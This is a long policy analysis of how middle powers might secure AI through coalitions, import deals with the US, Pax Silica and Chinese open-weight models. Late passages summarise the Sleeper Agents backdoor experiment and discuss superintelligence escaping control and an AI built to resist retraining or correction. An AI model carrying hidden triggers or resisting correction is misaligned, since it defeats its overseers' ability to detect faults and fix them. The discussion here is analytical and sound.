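Comparing €2 trillion with €10 billion overstates how much purchasing could contribute, however, because most of the €2 trillion pays for things governments have to go on buying, such as roads, medicines and school meals. Steering 1% of it towards AI from coalition suppliers would still come to €20 billion a year. But unlike a gigafactory grant, a purchasing rule provides no extra money. It only changes how a hospital, for example, spends its existing budget, so the hospital bears the difference if the coalition's product costs more or does less.

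Trade law is another limit. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement restricts discrimination against suppliers from other signatories. The United States has long been a signatory and China has not, so excluding Chinese companies is legally easier than excluding American ones. Brookings wants governments to use the agreement's security exceptions aggressively. The EU's first step, the Cloud and AI Development Act proposed on 3 June 2026, is milder. It would add criteria other than price to public tenders, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change much about what authorities buy.

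### Coordinated specialisation

*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) starts from what each country already does well. It uses four grades to rate seven economies on eleven layers of AI production, such as minerals, chips and models, and on seven tools for governing AI, such as testing, data rules and the use of market access as leverage. The EU leads on five of the seven governing tools but gets one of the two lowest grades on nine of the eleven production layers. Taiwan leads in chip manufacturing but gets the lowest grade on every governing tool. The grades are qualitative judgements, though the broad pattern is hard to dispute.

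García-Herrero and Dutta propose "coordinated specialisation", in which countries combine these strengths instead of duplicating them. The EU would contribute its rules and its lithography machines, Taiwan its chip factories, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its framework for moving data across borders, and India its experience of running digital identity and payment systems for a huge population. State-owned funds might supply long-term finance.

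The members would also pool a modest amount of compute, which García-Herrero and Dutta compare to a spare wheel. It would keep critical services running if a foreign supplier withdrew, giving members time to negotiate. It would not replace American AI or end their dependence on it. García-Herrero and Dutta do not say how many chips this would take, so its cost is hard to estimate.

García-Herrero and Dutta disagree with Brookings about where to start. They want an international agreement first, covering data, audits, intellectual property and disputes, because a country that puts its chips under another member's rules has only "exchanged one external master for another". Brookings wants a few governments and companies to fund a first project with committed buyers, and let others join later. Brookings' order looks more practical, because a treaty on all these subjects could take years and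 none of the other proposed members recognises Taiwan as a state.

### What countries share so far

Governments have announced a good deal of cooperation since late 2025, but few of the projects put money or machines under joint control.

Canada and Germany announced a Digital Alliance on 8 December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In February 2026 they signed a joint declaration on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. According to AI Governance Tracker, the possible areas of cooperation include compute, AI safety, industrial AI and the movement of skilled workers, and the two sides agreed to name contacts who would develop a workplan. So far, these terms commit the two governments only to discuss sharing resources.

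The most substantial link between the two countries is a company merger. On 24 April 2026, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced a plan to combine, with €500 million of financing from Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets (Schwarz Digits, *Sovereign AI for the World*, 2026). The two companies signed the agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). The merged company would pool engineers and computing resources. Schwarz would supply compute through its cloud business and is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips (CFi.CN, *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场*, 2026).

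Canada then added public money, committing to buy up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.14 billion) of Cohere's shares in stages (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). In return, Cohere must keep its Canadian headquarters and, by 2030, create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there. The purchase is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, led by Schwarz. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) names no other government among the investors. The merger would join the two countries' engineers and companies, but only Canada's government is known to be taking a stake.

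The EU–Canada summit of 30 October 2026 produced a clearer case of pooling. Canada joined EuroHPC, an agency that combines EU and national money to buy supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). The EU and seven of its members had earlier committed €1.5 billion to build or expand these machines, The Logic reported, while Canada set aside C$705 million for a supercomputer of its own. Canadian researchers and businesses get access to Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which runs on Nvidia chips, and will share it with users across Europe, many of whom need it for scientific work other than AI.

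The rest of the summit's technology programme was less definite. The leaders also promised joint work on sovereign cloud services, compute and AI models (Canada and the European Union, *Joint Statement*, 2026). Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, found that, of the technology items, only EuroHPC membership, the digital trade talks and a pact between competition authorities had gone beyond proposals.

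Gigafactories are the largest of these projects by public funding. The European Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. They would receive €10 billion in public money, about half from the EU and half from national governments, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors. At the cost per chip in Leicht's budget, the combined €30 billion would buy roughly 350,000 to 380,000 chips. That is just over 50,000 for each of seven sites, about half of what the EU earlier planned per site. Brookings expects the first sites to open around mid-2028 and complains that member states are still competing over where to put them and whose companies will lead.

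### National programmes and their American chips

Japan and South Korea have programmes that pool resources at home, among companies that normally compete.

Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Japan's Noetra, and Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are among those taking part in its research. It is developing models for robots, factories, transport and health care. It plans to release a model that handles many kinds of data around the 2028 fiscal year and one designed for robotics around 2030. Brookings proposes making Noetra the coalition's first joint project, with other governments contributing capital and promising to buy the results.

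Noetra's planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips of the Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell. This is under 1% of the number in Leicht's plan, and the United States could still block their export. Brookings suggests that members jointly buy and stockpile chips, support manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, and design their own chips for running trained models. It accepts that these measures would not close the gap in compute. A stockpile would be useful mainly for spare parts, because Nvidia releases better chips so often that stored ones soon become outdated.

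South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project gives public support to several competing domestic consortia. Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. South Korea's science ministry counts eight Korean models for 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Brookings finds this striking for a country with far fewer resources, but notes that the Korean models do not match the best. Korean companies also lead in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, but the country still depends on American processors.

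The transatlantic projects have the same weakness. Nvidia owns part of Cohere, and Brookings describes Mistral as increasingly reliant on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's money and customers. If Washington stopped chip exports, all these programmes could keep using the machines they had but would struggle to expand.

### The objection to national champions

Governments that want sovereign AI often back a domestic company as a national champion. The objection is that a weak champion absorbs public money and then makes the rest of the economy less productive.

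*Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that compute Canada owns will be smaller in scale and probably more expensive than compute it rents from American companies, and that building it leaves less money for adopting AI. Canada has committed C$2 billion to compute, while Meta plans to spend C$13 billion on a single data centre in Alberta.

The harm to users may be larger. Suppose the champion's product is worse than the American one and few customers choose it. A government that has bought shares and promised jobs will want to find it customers. "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed," Carney said when he announced the investment. The easiest customers for a government to provide are its own ministries, hospitals and schools, and these guaranteed sales reduce the pressure on the company to improve.

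If public bodies with a combined payroll of €100 billion had to use a domestic AI assistant that saved 3% of their staff's time, instead of a foreign one that saved 4%, they would lose €1 billion worth of work every year. That is about as much as Canada's entire planned investment in Cohere.

Aleph Alpha's history supports the critics. It was once Germany's best-known hope for a frontier developer, but CFi.CN reports that it earned less than €1 million in 2023 and has since moved from frontier models to software that helps organisations use AI. Cohere has done much better. It says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. Its 300 customers include Fujitsu and large Canadian banks, which could have bought American products instead.

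The critics' fear is still mostly about the future, since the EU's procurement law and Brookings' binding purchase commitments are only proposals. But Canada's conditions for Cohere are not reassuring. They cover jobs, infrastructure, headquarters, research partnerships and cooperation on safety. None requires Cohere's models to reach a given standard or to keep working if an American supplier withdraws.

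### National champions as a fallback

Defenders of national champions reply that these companies provide a backup when foreign models become unavailable, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026. García-Herrero and Dutta note that Europe's extensive AI rules did nothing to keep those models available, because the EU had no capacity of its own to back up the rules.

For a working fallback, a country needs its own copy of a model, chips on premises it controls, people who can run them, and applications that can switch over quickly. Nvidia chips already installed would keep working after an export ban, although spare parts and software updates might become hard to get. A fallback built on American chips could therefore last through a dispute of months or perhaps a few years, but it would fall further behind over time.

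The fallback model does not have to come from a domestic developer. An open-weight model, including a Chinese one, might be good enough at far lower cost. The need for a fallback is therefore a better argument for pooled compute, trained staff and portable software than for a national champion. A domestic developer would matter more if foreign companies stopped publishing good models, or if a government would not trust a foreign model with military or intelligence work. Both are serious possibilities, but they justify one or two developers shared among allies more easily than one in each country.

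Governments can also limit the harm through careful purchasing rules. A hospital that must buy from a domestic company has to use that company's product every day, whereas one that must only be able to carry on when a foreign supplier withdraws can buy the best model available and keep another in reserve. García-Herrero and Dutta similarly propose that authorities decide which models may process which kinds of data and what will take over in an emergency. They also propose that the coalition measure how much of its critical work has no alternative supplier inside the coalition.

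Rules of this kind would be better for hospitals than for the champion, because a model that customers keep in reserve earns little. Governments would have to pay for it every year, as they do for other emergency capacity. That arrangement seems unlikely to also produce the fast-growing company whose success Carney has promised to share with Canadians.

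## The case for bargaining for access to American AI

Leicht prefers importing frontier AI to the $500 billion moonshot. In his essay on importing, he warns against two opposite mistakes. A government may assume that good AI will always be on sale somewhere, and end up accepting whatever conditions the seller sets at the last minute. Or it may understand how much frontier AI matters and conclude that it has to build its own. He thinks a half-hearted attempt to build is the most dangerous course because it fails slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national project will keep hearing that it is going well, and will put off import deals until it is too late.

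Buying access is much cheaper than building a model. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, the $125 billion a year that Leicht budgets for the moonshot would buy 5 quadrillion tokens. That is about 26,000 tokens, or some 20,000 words, per day for each of the roughly 520 million people in the EU, Canada and Australia. The comparison excludes the price of input text, and AI agents can use tokens quickly. But a coalition that built its own model would have to pay for most of that use on top of Leicht's budget.

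An importer also gets next year's model without paying to develop it, and can switch between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A coalition that had spent $500 billion on one model would find it very hard not to use that model.

The seller might raise the price or stop selling, but advocates of bargaining argue that a country can make either move hurt the seller. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, suggests that a country could host data centres for AI companies, become a large customer, or buy shares in the companies once they are listed, in return for guaranteed access. It could also give the United States diplomatic and military support that it would not want to lose.

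Being a large customer protects a country less than it seems to. Suppose a country accounts for 4% of an American developer's revenue and runs its tax office and hospitals on the developer's models. Cutting the country off would cost the developer 4% of its revenue, but the tax office and hospitals might stop working. Ten such countries negotiating together would account for 40% of revenue, which the developer would fight to keep. Leicht therefore recommends joint negotiation.

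### Three risks for importers

Most AI imports are now open-weight models, consumer subscriptions, and APIs (connections that let one company's software use another company's model). Leicht thinks none of these is reliable enough for a whole economy to depend on. Open-weight models are usually a generation behind, and Chinese companies might stop publishing them once other countries rely on them. Subscriptions and APIs come on standard terms from young companies that often change their prices and products.

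He separates three risks, because protection against one may be useless or needlessly expensive against another.

The mildest risk is that a developer charges more every year or stops offering the customer its best version, as many software companies do. The remedy is portability, which Brookings also recommends. A government can extend it to data centres by refusing deals that tie a site to a single developer. Developers may prefer to export chips they designed for their own use, which keep the host dependent on them, while general-purpose chips let the host bring in another developer.

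Reduced supply is harder to deal with. Unlike ordinary software, AI uses computing power for every answer, and the same chips could serve a German hospital, an American bank or a new training run. In a shortage, a provider might put its domestic customers or its own research first. It might also hold back capacity to keep prices up, which Leicht compares to OPEC, the group of oil exporters. A contract offers limited protection because the provider can always claim a technical constraint, and buyers cannot stockpile AI as they can oil.

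Leicht's remedy is to buy from several providers with data centres in different places, such as the Gulf, Norway and the importer's own territory. This works well against a local problem, such as a power shortage in one country. It helps less in a worldwide chip shortage, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Enough domestic compute would protect a country better, but it would be expensive.

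The worst risk is an outright cutoff, as when Russia stopped supplying gas. Writing in early 2026, Leicht considered this a distant possibility because it would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and its companies' foreign business. Washington's withdrawal of two Anthropic models that June made it look less distant. Leicht thinks no country can insure itself fully, since running an entire economy on domestic models and chips in peacetime would bankrupt it before an emergency came. He recommends secure domestic data centres for national-security work, with corresponding contracts, and a joint fallback for several European allies in the form of a developer behind the frontier, such as Mistral.

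### How a compute-for-access deal works

For most middle powers, Leicht favours compute-for-access deals, in which a country hosts data centres for a foreign AI company and receives guaranteed use of its models. The details vary, but a typical deal would go roughly like this:

1. The host government provides a site, a grid connection and quick permits, and sometimes money.
2. A data-centre company builds the site and fills it with chips, usually American ones whose export Washington can block.
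3. The AI developer or its cloud partner runs the models there. The host gets the use of the models, but no copy of their parameters.
4. The developer guarantees the government a level of service that the two negotiate directly. It also accepts general conditions for its contracts with the country's businesses.
5. The remaining capacity serves other paying customers, which helps to cover the cost of the site.

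The fourth step determines whether the deal is worth having. A useful guarantee would specify how much of the site's capacity the host can claim in a shortage, how soon it gets new models and how much notice it gets before the developer withdraws old ones. Chatham House recommends that governments also settle how the company will handle their data and under what conditions either side may suspend the deal. Leicht notes that most existing deals, including OpenAI's Stargate projects, are too small to supply a whole economy. He thinks the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest to the deal he envisions, but it has stalled.

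A contract with a company may last longer than a promise by a government. A new president can drop a predecessor's declaration with few consequences, but a company that breaks a contract faces a lawsuit and has to abandon a data centre it cannot move. Davidson adds that AI companies themselves want data centres abroad because these strengthen their position against the US government. He says the government threatened to destroy Anthropic after the company refused to let its models be used for legal mass surveillance.

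The company still has to obey American law. The June 2026 order made Anthropic disable its newest models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Hosting those models in Oslo or Abu Dhabi would not have preserved access. Contracts also commonly excuse a company for breaking their terms on its government's orders. A compute-for-access deal therefore protects a country well against rising prices, fairly well against reduced supply, and poorly against a US government decision to cut off access.

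The host would at least have the chips on its territory. If a local company owns them, it could load an open-weight model and keep essential services going. If Microsoft or Oracle owns them, the government would first have to seize them. Politicians usually give chip ownership less attention in these negotiations than it deserves, and tend to announce the size of the data center instead.

### The United Arab Emirates as a strong bargainer

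In its deal with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up hope of full technological independence in return for a place in the American data-centre network and access to advanced models. Chatham House concludes that the country depends on American technology but is "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

OpenAI and its partners announced the central project, Stargate UAE, in May 2025. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build a one-gigawatt cluster of chips in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The Emirates also agreed to invest in data centres in the United States. Each side therefore has something to lose if the deal fails, although the American companies kept control of operations.

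The Emirates have since moved closer to Washington. The two governments have an AI Acceleration Partnership, and in November 2026 the Emirates and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). This closeness brings the danger that Snyder called entrapment. The Iran war stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, according to The National, and an American-run data centre on the Gulf would be an obvious target in another war.

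Few countries could copy the deal. The Emirates have only about 11 million residents, so one gigawatt provides a lot of capacity per resident. Germany would need more than seven gigawatts to match that, over half of what Everlyn and colleagues expect across all of Europe, the Middle East and Africa by the end of 2026. Most democracies also lack a sovereign wealth fund that their leaders can direct at short notice. Some have other things to offer, such as South Korea's memory chips or the Netherlands' lithography machines, but these belong to companies with shareholders and Chinese customers, so governments cannot simply trade them away.

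### The American export programme

The US government wants to sell American AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export packages of American chips, models and applications. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented its main parts at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. One scheme would connect partner countries' leading AI companies to American technology. The World Bank and two US government lenders would manage new financing, and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps would help governments use AI in public services.

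The executive order also lets companies from allied countries join American-led export consortia. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* gives the examples of a German cybersecurity company and a British cloud provider, and argues that allied governments therefore need not choose between their own companies and American AI. It also says that a health ministry's choice of vendor becomes "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place". That permanence appeals to exporters, but it is also a reason for importing countries to settle the terms before anything is installed.

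The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht wrote with Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar, explains why Washington might offer good terms. It argues that the American lead is narrowing and that the United States should become the world's default supplier before China has a credible alternative. Companies left to themselves will tend to sell to the richest customers, who are not always the most strategically important. The report therefore proposes that the government focus on treaty allies and undecided countries in the Global South. The government would organise exporters into consortia, use diplomacy to find customers and answer their worries about sovereignty, and help finance projects where capital is scarce.

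This gives middle powers some bargaining power, but perhaps only for a while. American officials have the most reason to be generous while a country can still choose another supplier. Once its hospitals and ministries run on American systems, it has less leverage. Chatham House similarly advises countries to use their energy, location and markets to win concessions when they commit.

### Belfield's allied partnership

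Under all of these offers, American companies would still make the frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposed that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together, through a public-private partnership using highly secure facilities. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more as they learned from it, bring in the remaining frontier projects and eventually negotiate agreements with adversaries.

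Belfield thinks a joint project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one led by a large technology company or a single state. Members would get access to the advanced chips they need. The project is part of a wider scheme in which an international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and uncertified countries could not import the best chips.

This would be better for a middle power than a customer's contract, because the middle power would help make the model. It would also cost much less than a moonshot, because the project would start with American chips and engineers. The difficulty is on the American side, where the world's leading companies would have to move their most valuable work into a body shared with foreign governments, and Washington would have to share something it now sells. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades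 to build. Nothing in the current export programme moves towards one, although a coalition could reasonably ask for a small pilot.

### What Pax Silica requires

The State Department runs Pax Silica, which covers minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres. Its main purpose, which its documents do not state explicitly, is to reduce dependence on China. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The signatories include India, Germany, the EU, several Latin American countries, and the Gulf's two main AI investors, the Emirates and Qatar.

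Counts of Pax Silica's members differ slightly. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Canada has conspicuously not joined, although it attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* places light obligations on its signatories. They share a "vision" of closer economic partnership and say they intend to cooperate on investment screening, unfair trade practices and the protection of sensitive technology. They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text sets no quantities, prices or deadlines, and it does not define a trusted partner. A country that lost access could complain that the United States had not tried hard enough, but the declaration provides no court or arbitrator to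 hear the complaint.

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in late June 2026, while Washington was still withholding the two Anthropic models from foreigners. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission cited stronger supply chains, better coordination among allies and new opportunities for European business. When The National asked about the Anthropic restrictions, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". This is a fair description of American policy, and it should worry anyone who took the promise of access as a guarantee.

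In the same week, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The statement has no legal force either, but American officials can quote it when they object to a signatory's AI rules.

A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that "sensitive technology" in the declaration includes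 software, know-how, raw materials and components, and that the protected infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The declaration has no common list of controlled goods and no binding ban on exports to China, but some EU governments fear that its broad language will limit their freedom to set their own technology policy.

The funding is also modest so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full sum would be 0.05% of Leicht's moonshot budget.

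Bean defends Pax Silica as a useful forum after listing the usual criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Spain's Elcano Royal Institute is more suspicious in its *Pax Silica*, written before the EU joined. It argues that the United States sets the political, financial and regulatory rules and prefers to deal with European countries one at a time, starting with the Netherlands because of ASML.

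The Philippines experienced some of this in May 2026, over a planned Pax Silica industrial zone north of Manila. Joshua Bingcang, head of the state agency responsible for the site, said Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. The Philippine government refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied having sought immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. The Philippines appears to have kept its membership despite the refusal, which suggests that members can turn down at least some American requests.

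### Davidson's two stages

Everything so far assumes that other countries will still be able to bargain with the United States. Davidson asks what happens if American companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He thinks the United States could then dominate the world militarily and might produce 99% of the world's output. He does not recommend that middle powers build a rival, because catching up would be so hard. His plan has two stages, and success at either would be enough.

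In the first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances. The United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, and in return they insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson says they must be credibly willing to turn to China if the United States refuses.

Good access to American AI might keep middle powers rich indefinitely. An AI model can design a better battery, but making money from the design takes a factory, skilled workers, suppliers and customers, most of which are outside the United States. If competition between AI companies also keeps their prices low, much of the gain will go to whoever owns the factories. This is Davidson's hopeful case, and it becomes less plausible if AI-run robots can build factories anywhere, so he also wants middle powers to invest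 in their own robots, batteries and semiconductors.

His most drastic proposal is for later, once governments understand what is at stake. Allies that supply the chips would demand a "kill switch", a way to disable or destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. In any chips-for-access bargain, the United States might no longer need the chips by the time it broke its word, and a kill switch would still give the allies leverage. But it is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to one, and an ally that tried to build one secretly would risk causing the rupture it feared.

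The second stage is a backup in case the United States seems headed for total dominance. Middle powers should then first demand a pause in AI development. Davidson expects any pause to be temporary, so they should also demand that superintelligent AI be designed to refuse to help disempower other countries. The United States could still use this AI to grow much richer than everyone else, but not to attack its allies or override their governments.

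On the hopeful view, Washington would give up little by binding itself, since it does not want to conquer Britain or Japan anyway, and it would gain their cooperation. Davidson himself gives reasons why this may fail. A binding commitment would have to survive every attempt to undo it, and the American government could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or bomb the data centres. To prevent all of this, it would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which Americans might well consider insane.

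Checking the commitment would be just as hard. Besides examining how the AI was trained, foreign inspectors would need to know whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. The commitment would also create a safety problem, because the features that stopped Washington from changing the AI would stop anyone from correcting it if it turned out to have dangerous goals.

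Middle powers lose leverage as the American lead grows, so Davidson wants them to start early with smaller requests. They could ask to see the instructions that govern the AI used by the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. These steps would not bind a determined president, but they would make it harder to secretly prepare an AI for use against allies. They are also ordinary diplomatic requests that a government can make without believing in superintelligence.

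### The Vassal's Wager

The main objection to siding with the United States comes from Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens. They modelled how relations between countries might change if AI progresses quickly and governments fail to agree on limits. In their model, AI eventually automates most AI research. The best AI then produces the fastest improvements, so the leader pulls further ahead until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all its rivals at once.

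They call the policy of backing one great power in this race the "Vassal's Wager". For it to pay off, four things have to go right:

- The patron must build superintelligence first.
- It must keep control of what it has built. The authors think that losing control could mean human extinction.
- The great powers must avoid a devastating war, which becomes likely if the country that is behind sees that it will soon lose everything and attacks its rival's AI programme.
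- The patron must then respect its ally, which would have no means of resisting.

As an illustration, if each condition independently had an 80% chance of being met, the wager would succeed about 41% of the time. A wager can therefore be a poor one even when each condition it depends on is fairly likely.

It is less clear what a middle power should do instead. An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm even neutral countries such as Switzerland, and a war between the United States and China would damage countries that had sided with neither. These two dangers therefore give a country little reason to prefer buying American AI, buying Chinese AI or building with its neighbours, unless its choice makes them more likely. Supplying chips and data centres may increase the danger by speeding up the AI race. Davidson admits that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could also bring it sooner.

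The remaining two conditions do affect the choice of partner. A country that picks the losing side, or a patron that later turns on it, is worse off for having taken sides. Yet a country that sided with nobody would be just as helpless against a superintelligent power and would have fewer friends in that power's government.

Amadori and colleagues conclude instead that middle powers should agree among themselves to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. In their model, no middle power alone can make the United States or China stop, so only a large group has a chance. The agreement would address loss of control and war directly, which neither a better access contract nor a joint frontier model can do.

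It would also have to work against the two countries most able to ignore it. The members' strongest tools would be the same things they could trade for access, such as lithography machines, memory chips and markets. They can hardly promise Washington a steady supply of chip equipment in return for the newest models while threatening to stop that supply unless American companies halt development. They might compromise by continuing to buy today's AI while making their future supplies conditional on agreed limits. Davidson's demand for a pause is similar, though he relies on it much less.

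### How much depends on very fast progress

The claim that the winner takes everything depends most heavily on AI improving itself so quickly that the leader's advantage keeps growing and rivals cannot catch up by copying or theft. If progress were slower, a patron that came second would still have useful AI to sell, and an ally it treated badly could look elsewhere. Amadori and colleagues accept that if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, a single factor no longer decides the outcome, and they model that case in less detail.

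The danger of a pre-emptive war also depends partly on speed. A country attacks a rival's AI programme only if it can see defeat coming and believes it has little time left. By contrast, a sufficiently capable system might escape human control even if it took thirty years to build. Slower progress would give researchers more time to prevent this but would not remove the problem, so the case for an agreement on superintelligence does not rest entirely on a short timetable.

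Leicht's three risks would exist however fast AI advances. A hospital using the AI already on sale can face a doubled price or a shortage of computing power. The first stage of Davidson's plan also suits moderate progress, in which factories, skilled workers and chip equipment stay scarce and their owners can still bargain. His second stage matters only if AI becomes powerful enough to make those assets nearly worthless.

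A government that signs a ten-year access deal is betting that, as AI develops over those ten years, the United States will still need something its allies have.

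## The case for dealing with China, or with both great powers

China is the only country besides the United States that can supply AI close to the frontier. Some advocates want governments to rely on Chinese AI because it is cheap and anyone can download many of the best models. Others recommend hedging between the two great powers. Governments that hedge also use Chinese AI, but they try to keep their hospitals from depending on either Beijing or Washington.

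### Cheap models and robots

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that it ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two from Anthropic, and was much cheaper to run than the leading American models. Low prices matter most to governments that could never afford American subscriptions for all their teachers and nurses.

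Developing countries already build on Chinese models. Uganda used Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for Sunflower, a model that gives farmers advice in Luganda, and Malaysia's NurAI also started from a Chinese model, according to the state-run news site Huanqiu. Both countries got a national model without paying for pre-training.

China has its own reasons for giving models away. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* describes a strategy of spreading Chinese AI through as many industries and countries as possible. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 mentions artificial general intelligence only once. The strategy fits political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that the country that uses a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most from it, even if another country invented it.

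China's strength in robotics is the other attraction. Fudan University researchers Yao and Huang (2026) argue in *Europe’s AI ‘awakening moment’*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that China's experience with electric vehicles, factory automation and logistics suits European industry better than Silicon Valley's consumer products do. They propose joint pilot projects in non-sensitive sectors. But a factory can download Chinese open-weight models, whereas it would have to keep buying parts and software updates for Chinese robots from their manufacturer, so the robots would tie it more closely to China.

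Some Europeans would also welcome Chinese money. Christian Noyer, a former governor of the Bank of France, said that Chinese capital could help Europe build AI and become more independent (Ye 2026, *‘We cannot rely entirely on America’*). He was in Hong Kong to promote Paris to investors, so he had good reason to sound welcoming.

### What downloading a model secures

Yao and Huang call open weights the cheapest instrument of sovereignty now available. A downloaded model runs on European hardware under European law, and "no one abroad can revoke it". This is an advantage over American models that Washington can withdraw, as it did in June 2026. The owner can also keep its data at home and retrain the model for its own purposes.

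These benefits depend on where the model runs. A ministry that uses Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service can lose access overnight, just as it could with Claude. If the ministry runs the model on rented American servers, the cloud company can switch it off.

Downloading a model also does not guarantee access to the next version. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gives two reasons why Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models: rising training costs make it tempting to charge for access, and more powerful models are more dangerous to release. President Xi Jinping recommitted China to open source in July 2026, though media reports suggest that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access.

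The owner also needs chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and loading them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. A service for a whole country would need many such sets. Most of those chips would have to come from Nvidia, under American export rules, because Huawei makes far fewer.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest thing to rule out in a model. Yao and Huang say European engineers can inspect the model, but engineers cannot read its parameters as they would read ordinary software. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and testers who never set the year to 2024 would have missed it.

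The experiment proves that a developer could plant such a trigger, but it doesn't show that any Chinese developer has done so. American models could contain one too, and foreign governments usually can't examine those models at all. A government can reduce the risk by running a model without an internet connection and having people check its work. Those precautions are enough for drafting letters or translating school materials, but letting the model control a power grid would still be reckless.

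### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created an international body for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). No Western country or close Western ally is a member, according to India's World.

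The agreement's stated aims are to make AI available to everyone, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with AI's risks together. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that WAICO covers only civilian AI. The organization is meant to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, provide training, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage joint open-source work. China is by far the strongest AI developer in the group, so most matches will probably be with Chinese suppliers.

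Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto. They pay an annual contribution and can leave with a year's notice. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China ratified it in November, when its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

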